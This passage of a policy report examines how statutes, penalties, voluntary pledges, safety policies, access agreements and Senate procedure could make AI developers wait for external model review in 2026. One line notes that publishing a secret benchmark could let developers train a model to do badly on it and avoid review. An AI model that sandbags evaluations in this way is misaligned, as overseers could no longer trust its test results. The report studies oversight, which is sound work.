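| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent danger above the damage or casualty threshold | The judge must agree first |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, body not settled | Model judged unsafe | Company can sue afterwards |
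| Third Way, government option | CAISI | Model fails its review | Decisions have time limits and are reversible where possible |
| Third Way, private option | A licensed IVO | Model fails its review | Government controls the licence |

The main difference between Anthropic's draft and the Senate's is whether customers can use the model while a judge decides the case. Anthropic's draft allows it until the government wins, while the Senate's forbids it until the company wins. Neither seems right for every case. A better rule might let the agency hold a model for five business days on its own authority, with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. If that rule had applied in June, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence about Fable 5 by June 22.

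It is unclear which of these will move forward. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### Objections to a power to hold

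The most serious objection is that the power to hold a release could be misused for political ends, and the Fable 5 episode illustrates the risk. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet the government issued no such order against it, and the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military work. This doesn't prove that the decision was political, but the government explained so little that nobody outside it could rule that out.

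Supporters of a statute reply that officials already have this power in practice, so Congress would only be limiting it. That is true only if the new procedure replaces the old ones. Otherwise an official who didn't like the new rules could send another export letter. Anthropic's draft prevents this, though perhaps too completely, since an unforeseen danger might not fit the three kinds of harm on its list. A statute could bar the use of export controls on ordinary access to a model but keep them for transfers of the weights. It could also adopt De Mooy's proposals: a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons for each and an appeal to a different authority.

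People who remember how long drug approvals can take worry that review will be slow. Developers release new models every few months, and Sexton warns that regulators can take years to act. A fixed review window with an expiry rule addresses much of this concern. The law also needs an emergency procedure that works over a weekend, because a review window doesn't help with dangers that appear after release.

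A costly procedure could also give the biggest developers an advantage, because they can afford lawyers and a month's delay. Most of the bills exempt small companies for this reason. The Office of Rep. Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act on the ground that it ties coverage to large research spending. Anthropic's earlier policy framework would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These limits would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. A lighter, publicly funded test for capable models from small developers would be better than no test.

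Trusted partners also get an advantage over competitors that have to wait. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations by August, with no published criteria for approval. Any law that allows staged release should require the government to publish the criteria and let other organisations apply.

A hold on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is useless once the developer has published the weights. A judge can order the developer to take down the download page but can't retrieve the copies. For these models the decision has to come before release, and requiring a licence looks more reasonable than it does for a model that a company can quickly switch off.

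Foreign models are harder to hold because an American agency can't order a Chinese company to wait, although it could stop American cloud companies from offering the model. Anthropic's list of models that matched Fable 5's demonstration includes Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that's right, taking Fable 5 offline protected nobody from that technique. This is a good argument against holding a model for something its competitors can already do, but a weak one when the capability is new.

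Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A statute could require whoever decides on a hold to consider the same criteria. The developer's own assessment shouldn't be decisive, because the developer can nearly always name a rival model that seems just as bad.

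### How merger control enforces a standstill

For decades, competition authorities have stopped companies from acting before a review is over. Under EU law, companies planning a large merger must notify the European Commission and can't complete the deal until the Commission clears it. The first stage takes 25 working days, and an in-depth investigation normally takes another 90. This standstill is automatic, so officials don't have to show that a deal is harmful to make the companies wait. An AI statute could likewise automatically bar release during the review window. Officials would then need the power to hold only to keep a model back for longer or to withdraw one already in use.

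The telecoms company Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal in December 2014. The Commission approved the purchase the following April, with conditions, but later concluded that Altice had acted as the owner too early. The contract let Altice veto some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and Altice had given instructions on a marketing campaign and received confidential commercial information. In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million, which the EU courts later reduced to about €115 million.

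Altice had to pay even though the Commission had found the deal acceptable. An AI statute should likewise punish an early release whether or not the model turns out to be safe. If only dangerous models led to fines, a developer confident that its model was safe would release early. The case also shows that a company can breach a standstill gradually. A developer that gives a large customer "technical previews" during the review does something similar.

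Companies can ask the Commission to lift the standstill in a particular case. AI developers should have that option too, for instance when a rival has released a comparable model or hospitals urgently need a repair, but they should have to ask before releasing.

Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in 2020 to buy GRAIL, the developer of a blood test for cancer. It completed the purchase in August 2021, while the European Commission was still investigating the deal. In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million, about the legal maximum of 10% of yearly turnover. The Commission found that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and considered what it could earn by going ahead.

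GRAIL had no European sales, so the deal fell below the EU's normal thresholds. The Commission had taken the case at the request of national authorities that couldn't have reviewed it under their own laws. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction to take such cases, and within days the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. Illumina had already spun off GRAIL by then, partly because American regulators also opposed the deal.

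The more likely a court is to cancel a penalty, the less it deters a developer from breaching a standstill. The June letter to Anthropic had this weakness because its threats depended on a new reading of export law. A precise trigger therefore makes the fine believable, in addition to giving the reviewer notice.

### How large the fine has to be

Let G be what a developer gains by releasing early, F the fine and p the chance that it actually has to pay. Early release is profitable whenever G is greater than pF, so a fine deters it only if

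F > G ÷ p.

Press reports in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Suppose that a developer of that size would earn 5% more while it had a new model on the market, that it releases the model 30 days early, and that it has a 50% chance of paying for it. (The 5% and the 50% are assumptions.) Its gain is

$70 billion × 0.05 × 30/365 ≈ $288 million,

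and the fine has to exceed $288 million ÷ 0.5, or about $575 million. Over 30 days that is about $19 million a day.

A developer can't hide a public launch, so p might be close to 1 in that case, and about $9.6 million a day would be enough. The 50% figure is more realistic for breaches that outsiders can't see, such as giving a partner secret access or changing the model after the reviewer has tested it. It would also make sense for an open breach of a law that might not survive in court.

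In the first section's example, a fine that the developer was certain to pay had to exceed $150 million to deter early release. If the developer had only a 50% chance of getting caught, it would also lose its $50 million of reputation only half the time. Early release would still spare it $200 million in losses, so a fine F would deter it only if 0.5 × (F + $50 million) > $200 million, which means the fine would have to exceed $350 million.

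Both sums probably set the fine too low because they count only what the developer gains during the delay. Customers who switch on the first day may stay for years. If early release permanently won the $70 billion developer an extra 1% of its revenue, it would gain $700 million a year. With a 50% chance of having to pay, the developer would need to face a fine of $1.4 billion to offset even one year of that gain. A daily fine that stops when the review window ends can't account for these later gains, so the law could add a second penalty based on what the developer earned from the early release.

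A developer might stop fixing small flaws if it faced a very large fine, such as $1 billion, for misjudging whether an update was "substantial". Developers should therefore be able to ask the reviewer beforehand and rely on the answer, and the highest penalties should be reserved for concealment or defiance.

### What the penalties on offer would punish

The largest penalties in current laws and bills are in the right range, but most apply to conduct other than releasing a model during a review.

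| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own published framework |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaching duties for general-purpose models, refusing information or access, ignoring the Commission's demands |
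| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Breaching its shutdown and reporting duties, or an order to slow or shut down a system |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Breaching its safety and audit duties, or an order to suspend or restrict a model |

California's $1 million penalty is less than a tenth of what the developer in the example gains in two days. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though it doesn't impose a standstill itself. If a developer promised a 30-day outside review in its framework, California's attorney general could sue over a shorter one. The penalty is so small that the publicity would probably matter more, and a developer worried about publicity could leave the promise out.

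Article 101 allows a much larger fine, up to 3% of turnover, which is $2.1 billion on turnover of $70 billion. But the law uses turnover from the previous financial year, and AI companies grow quickly. If the developer's turnover had been $20 billion that year, the cap would be $600 million, barely above the amount needed. The AI Act also doesn't generally forbid release during an outside evaluation. The Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a provider that ignores the demand, so Article 101 is better suited to enforcing a hold than to making a developer wait for an evaluation to finish.

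The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Its penalty of $20 million a day is slightly more than the $19 million in the example. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face, which happened days before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude a new system at launch.

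*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the bill's ordinary penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a month. A developer that stood to gain $288 million would treat that as a business expense. PolicyRisk puts the maximum for defying an emergency order at $10 million a day, just above the $9.6 million a day needed to offset that gain over a month if the breach is certain to be discovered. Willful defiance could also bring up to ten years in prison, which may deter a chief executive on day 10 more than any fine the company's shareholders would pay.

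None of the four sets a penalty specifically for releasing a model before a review has finished. A drafter could add one by combining a standstill with a fine of up to 3% of current annualised revenue, plus whatever the developer earned by releasing early. Better detection would allow a smaller fine, which would be easier to get through a legislature. If the chance of having to pay rose from 50% to 90%, the fine needed in the example would fall from $575 million to about $320 million.

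## Bind the developer where no statute does

Without a statute, nobody can fine a developer for releasing a model in the middle of a review. Developers have still made many promises about reviews, and how well each one binds depends largely on who can enforce it, who can change it and how fast. People tend to overlook speed, but a developer that can rewrite its promise overnight can release a model before the review ends without breaking that promise.

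### Public pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define a level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company decides for itself what is intolerable, and nobody is responsible for hearing complaints. When British lawmakers thought Google DeepMind had broken its commitments, they could only write an open letter.

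President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check it again, and an independent board committee reads the audits and enforces repairs. None of these layers requires a company to wait for anyone before releasing a model. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

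CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31 and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027. The dates help because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. A signatory can still withdraw at any time, and would lose mainly the president's goodwill, which may matter a lot now but not at all under the next president.

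### Published safety policies

A company's own safety policy is usually more specific than a pledge, but the company can change it alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, probably the best-known example, was first published in 2023 and committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, Anthropic instead publishes roadmaps of the safeguards it hopes to build and regular reports on the risks its models pose.

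Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that capability thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, and that a single company might not be able to build some of the strongest protections in its old policy. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

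The developer in the first section would make Kaplan's argument on day 10, and it has some merit if the rival's model is as dangerous. But a footnote in the old policy already covered that case. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without adequate safeguards, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to make a claim about a rival that outsiders could dispute, whereas the new version requires only a judgement about Anthropic's own lead.

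Anthropic did at least change its policy openly. The old rules required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic also had to publish a new version before it took effect. But the rules set no minimum notice period, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

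That was also the day Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. No public evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic might also have judged its safeguards adequate under the old policy. But outsiders can't rule out that the company changed its rules to suit a particular model, and a waiting period would have removed that suspicion.

### Access agreements with government testers

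In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to their models for testing "prior to and following" public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memorandums of understanding they signed as "non-legally binding". Either side could break the agreements or withdraw from them without being sued by the other.

CAISI, the American tester, has changed along with the agreements. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the findings, while others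 think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Both could happen, and neither would require a developer's consent.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without giving the British institute, AISI, access to it. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says Politico reported later that month that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, and that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

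The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy can't have been a complete ban. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of US organisations, so it is unclear whether the request was the reason.

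The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites an October 11 Telegraph report that Washington had withdrawn the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House doesn't appear to have published the request or its withdrawal.

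American testers have a decent case for going first, because they can repair government systems before more people learn what a model can do. But if a developer sets aside 30 days for all outside testing and the Americans use all 30, AISI gets none. An access agreement should therefore give each reviewer its own minimum period, or let them work at the same time. It should also require the developer to disclose any request to withhold a model from a reviewer, unless the law forbids disclosure. The developer could then truthfully tell an official that it has to disclose such a request, and the official may decide not to make it.

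### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The American government's own plan for early access comes from Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The president signed it on June 2, 2026. Much of the order concerns the cyber defence of government and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for developers, in consultation with other officials.

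The testing process is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

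The framework is voluntary. Under it, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they "plan to release" it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

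The developer's own plan sets the end of the access period. The order doesn't require the developer to change that plan if the tests go badly, or the government to publish its findings.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and section 5 does not affect any authority that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to take Anthropic's models offline.

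The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government or any other person. A developer couldn't sue under the order if officials kept its model for 45 days, and a citizen couldn't sue under it if a developer refused to take part. The president can replace the whole arrangement by signing another order.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an involuntary licensing regime, and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could damage a company's reputation and invite national-security scrutiny. This more cautious reading seems right, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol although no order forced it to. Such pressure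 can work very well, but it depends entirely on what current officials want.

### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by August 1, 60 days after the order. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House planned to meet with industry partners to discuss the text (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from previews of the framework, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

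The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the benchmark would let developers train a model to do badly on the test questions and avoid review. It could also reveal to a foreign intelligence service which attacks American officials fear most and which ones they know how to detect. Developers have their own secrets too, and might share less if they expected it to become public.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, but they don't justify hiding how long a review lasts or what happens when it ends. The order makes only the benchmark classified, not the framework. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret. She points out that the government has long published the key lengths that make an encryption product subject to export controls, while keeping its methods of assessing products classified. She proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed,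 how long it took and what it decided. If the reviewing body failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end its authority until Congress renewed it.

Secrecy also makes the framework less durable. If officials shortened the access period from 30 days to 10, customers and most developers wouldn't know. A participating company could still advertise that its model had completed the government's review, and outsiders couldn't tell what the review had involved.

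Several groups have tried to get the framework's text. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, went to court to enforce a request for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

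By then the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The group is considering whether to require AI laboratories to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the group lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. It isn't clear whether the group will revise, replace or keep the August framework.

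### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the developer's offices can watch training, learn about a release when the staff do, and see how people use the model internally, instead of waiting for the developer to send a model. This would deal with most of the late notice described earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

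American bank regulators have stationed examiners inside banks for years, with mixed results. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left important figures out of its routine reports to the examiners. Those examiners had legal powers that an invited AI evaluator won't have. Working on site helps only if the evaluator can look at systems directly, without having to request a report.

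The strength of this arrangement depends on the contract. If the developer can end it on a month's notice, the evaluator knows it may lose the work by reporting an unwelcome finding before a launch. A fixed two-year term would cover several releases. The contract should also let the evaluator say publicly that the developer dismissed it or refused it access, even if the details stay confidential. A court could enforce these terms, unlike a pledge.

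Evaluators also need someone to report to. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government checks compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A board can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a system, but directors normally also have to consider shareholders' financial interests.

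### Board committees and state attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission alongside its duty to shareholders, under the control of the OpenAI nonprofit. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could each have gone to court to block the change. Both extracted promises from OpenAI in return for not objecting. These promises worked much like lawsuit settlements, though neither attorney general had sued.

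Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out her conditions in a statement of no objection. Under those conditions, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information its directors get.

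California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that covered safety among other subjects, and said his office would monitor the company closely.

This is probably the strongest instrument any developer has accepted without a statute. It gives named people the power to stop a release, and the company's managers can't abolish the committee by themselves. The condition about shareholders also removes the usual excuse for releasing early. If the rival in the first section's example launched on day 10, OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether waiting served the mission, and they could not consider the $200 million.

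The arrangement also has gaps. The committee may stop a release but doesn't have to, and it has no guaranteed minimum time to examine a model. Most of the nonprofit's directors sat on the company's board at first, and Delaware required only that at least two of them, including the committee's chair, be off that board within a year. The nonprofit held about a quarter of the company's shares, so delaying a successful product would cost it money too.

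OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, but it doesn't need her consent. She could presumably go to court if a change broke the conditions. Both attorneys general are elected, though, and a successor might care less.

The table sets out how each instrument handles enforcement and change.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | How fast |
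|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, White House accord | Nobody directly | Any signatory, by leaving | Same day |
| Published safety policy | Nobody directly, unless a law requires the company to follow it | The company | Same day, unless the policy sets a delay |
| Access agreement with CAISI or AISI | Nobody | Either side | Same day |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | The president | Same day |
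| Contract with an embedded evaluator | Either side, in court | Both sides, or whichever may end it | The contract's notice period |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's board and the state attorneys general | OpenAI | After advance notice to Delaware |

### How law can attach to a voluntary promise

A developer can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise it made voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose statements mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choices. In 2012 Facebook accepted a 20-year FTC order over broken privacy promises. It paid no fine then, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A developer in the middle of a 30-day review won't worry much about a penalty seven years away, but once a company is under such an order, breaking the promise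 again becomes far more expensive.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps make the administration's policy towards the companies he is investigating. That could speed up enforcement or make it easier to drop a case in exchange for something else.

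California's SB 53 goes further, because it makes a large developer's published safety framework binding and forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with it. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A developer could therefore weaken its framework and release a model before explaining the change. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't necessarily change anything that California could enforce.

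No court or regulator appears to have decided a complaint that an AI developer broke its own review promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied it, and no public ruling seems to have followed. Until someone wins a case like this, developers' lawyers can only guess how strictly a judge would read a framework, and they will probably interpret ambiguous wording in the developer's favour.

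Investors can sue as well. A company that sells shares, publicly or privately, may not knowingly or recklessly mislead buyers about something important. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about safety, and its new owner settled for $265 million. In 2019, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about following the rules were too general for investors to rely on. A developer's claim that outside evaluators had 20 business days with every model is therefore much easier to sue over than a claim that it takes safety seriously. But shareholders generally need to show that they lost money when the truth came out, and an early release may well raise the share price.

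Customers could get a more direct remedy if the developer put its promise in their contracts. In the first section's example, customers had already signed by day 10, so their $100 million no longer gave the developer a reason to wait. If the contracts let those customers leave when the developer cuts a review short, and they all did, breaking the promise would cost the developer $100 million in business and $50 million in reputation. Waiting would still cost $200 million, so the contracts would also need to promise the customers more than $50 million in compensation.

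Automatic compensation works better than a right to cancel because some customers will want the new model and won't leave. The compensation can't be too large, though, because American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. A customer that merely got a better model early would have trouble showing any loss, so compensation works best for hospitals, banks and others that would have to pay for their own testing if the developer skipped the review.

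### Rules for changing the promise

Nearly everything above depends on the promise's wording on the day someone tries to enforce it, so a drafter should be as careful about the rules for amending it as about the review itself.

The developer should publish any proposed change with its reasons, and a weaker version should take effect only after a delay longer than the longest possible review. The review proposed earlier could take 43 business days, or about 60 calendar days, with an extension, repairs and a referral. A 90-day delay leaves some margin for pauses. If Anthropic had followed this rule, version 3.0 would have taken effect on May 25, 2026, and the old promise to pause would still have applied when Mythos Preview launched in April.

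A stricter version can apply immediately. But most rewrites are stricter in some places and weaker in others, as Anthropic's was, and the developer will describe the whole rewrite as an improvement. It's safer to let both the old and new versions apply until the delay is over. Anthropic would then have started publishing its new risk reports in February, and its promise to pause would have stayed in force until May.

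No change should affect a review already under way, because people who rely on a promise have a good claim to the version they relied on. The FTC has applied a similar idea to privacy. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, with unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to information that customers had provided under a stricter one, and the company settled.

A rule about pending reviews still leaves a loophole, because the developer chooses when to submit the model. It may learn during training that the model is unusually good at hacking, announce a weaker policy, and delay submission until that policy takes effect. To prevent this, the commitment should tie each model to the policy in force when its main training run began. The developer would then have to decide whether to weaken its rules before it knows how dangerous the model will be or how close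 its rivals are, when it can think most calmly. The old policy should still apply if the developer later trains the model further.

Tying models to old rules can cause problems because training and review may take six months together, and by then a test in the policy may be obsolete or a rival's release may have made the wait pointless. The developer should therefore be able to apply a new version of the policy early if an outsider consents in writing. The outsider could be a small panel appointed for a fixed term or a state attorney general who already supervises the company, but it shouldn't be the reviewer, who may need the developer's next contract. If the outsider doesn't answer, the normal delay applies. The outsider should only be able to accept or refuse the change, because otherwise it could use a developer's emergency to bargain for unrelated concessions.

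The same 90-day delay has to apply to changes to the amendment rules. Otherwise the developer can delete the delay and rewrite the rest of the policy the next day.

The best objection to binding commitments is that developers will promise less if they can't easily change their minds. Anthropic might never have promised to pause in 2023 if it had expected to need an outsider's permission to withdraw the promise. A time limit makes the commitment easier to accept. A developer could promise 20 business days of outside review for every model whose training begins in the next two years, agree not to weaken the promise during that time, and then decide whether to renew it. Customers would know how long they could rely on the promise, and a developer that chose not to renew it would have to say so publicly before training the models that would escape review.

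## Use legislative procedure to force a decision

A developer that has made no commitments can ignore every arrangement in the previous section. Only a statute can bind it, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, although senators in both parties wanted to. Whoever controls a legislature's timetable can block a bill without voting against it, much as a developer can avoid a review without refusing one. Legislatures have procedures for bypassing that control, and for making a slow agency or an unwilling government act by a set date.

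### Unanimous consent and the Warner bill

The quickest way to pass a bill in the US Senate is by unanimous consent. A senator requests it, and if nobody objects, the bill passes immediately without a recorded vote. Any one of the 100 senators can end the attempt by objecting, so the procedure works best for uncontroversial bills.

Senator Mark Warner tried to force a decision on September 29, 2026, with a bill that did not yet have a number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or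 within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Warner argued that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every member he had talked to in either party thought Congress needed to act. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim cited the safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

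Cruz replied that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing number of differing state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He objected to legislating "hastily or in a closed manner", and said he was still working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

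Cruz's point about haste is a good one. Unanimous consent skips the committee stage, where members hear witnesses and amend the text, so even a senator who favours mandatory review might not want to create a regulator that way. The bill was also less modest than Warner implied. His July bill provided for 21 days' access and, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The September bill more than doubled the access period and made reporting compulsory.

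But Cruz chairs the committee that would normally hold those hearings. That same day, Everett and Gold quoted him as saying he was frustrated that his committee couldn't take up his own bill until the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress, because he and the Democrats had not agreed on it. A short agency hold that only a judge could extend, as proposed earlier, would probably have settled the argument about judges. The argument about state laws is harder to settle, because many Democrats want to keep the laws that Cruz wants to override.

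Even if Cruz had stayed silent, no law would have passed before the election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a bill on AI-generated sexual images that passed the Senate in January and was still waiting for the House in November.

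Even when a request fails, the opponent has to identify himself and usually gives his reasons, which the bill's supporters can then try to answer. Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was so open-ended that doctors might have to build a switch into software for checking prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A narrower definition of a covered model would have resolved that objection. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, but Kennedy declined because he thought another study would only add delay.

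### Cloture

If a senator objects, supporters need cloture, a vote to end debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. Supporters need 60 votes if all 100 seats are filled. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours before the Senate votes on the matter itself, which needs only a simple majority. They can also make supporters repeat the process, once to take up the bill and once to pass it, so a contested bill can occupy the Senate for more than a week.

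The majority leader therefore rations floor time, and by custom he alone decides which bills come up. Even sixty senators who support a bill can do little if he does not schedule it. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, faced this obstacle with their bill to require testing of models above a compute threshold. In a September letter that Solender obtained, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote and argued, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." On the day of Warner's request, Hawley also called for mandatory pre-deployment testing in *The Washington Post*.

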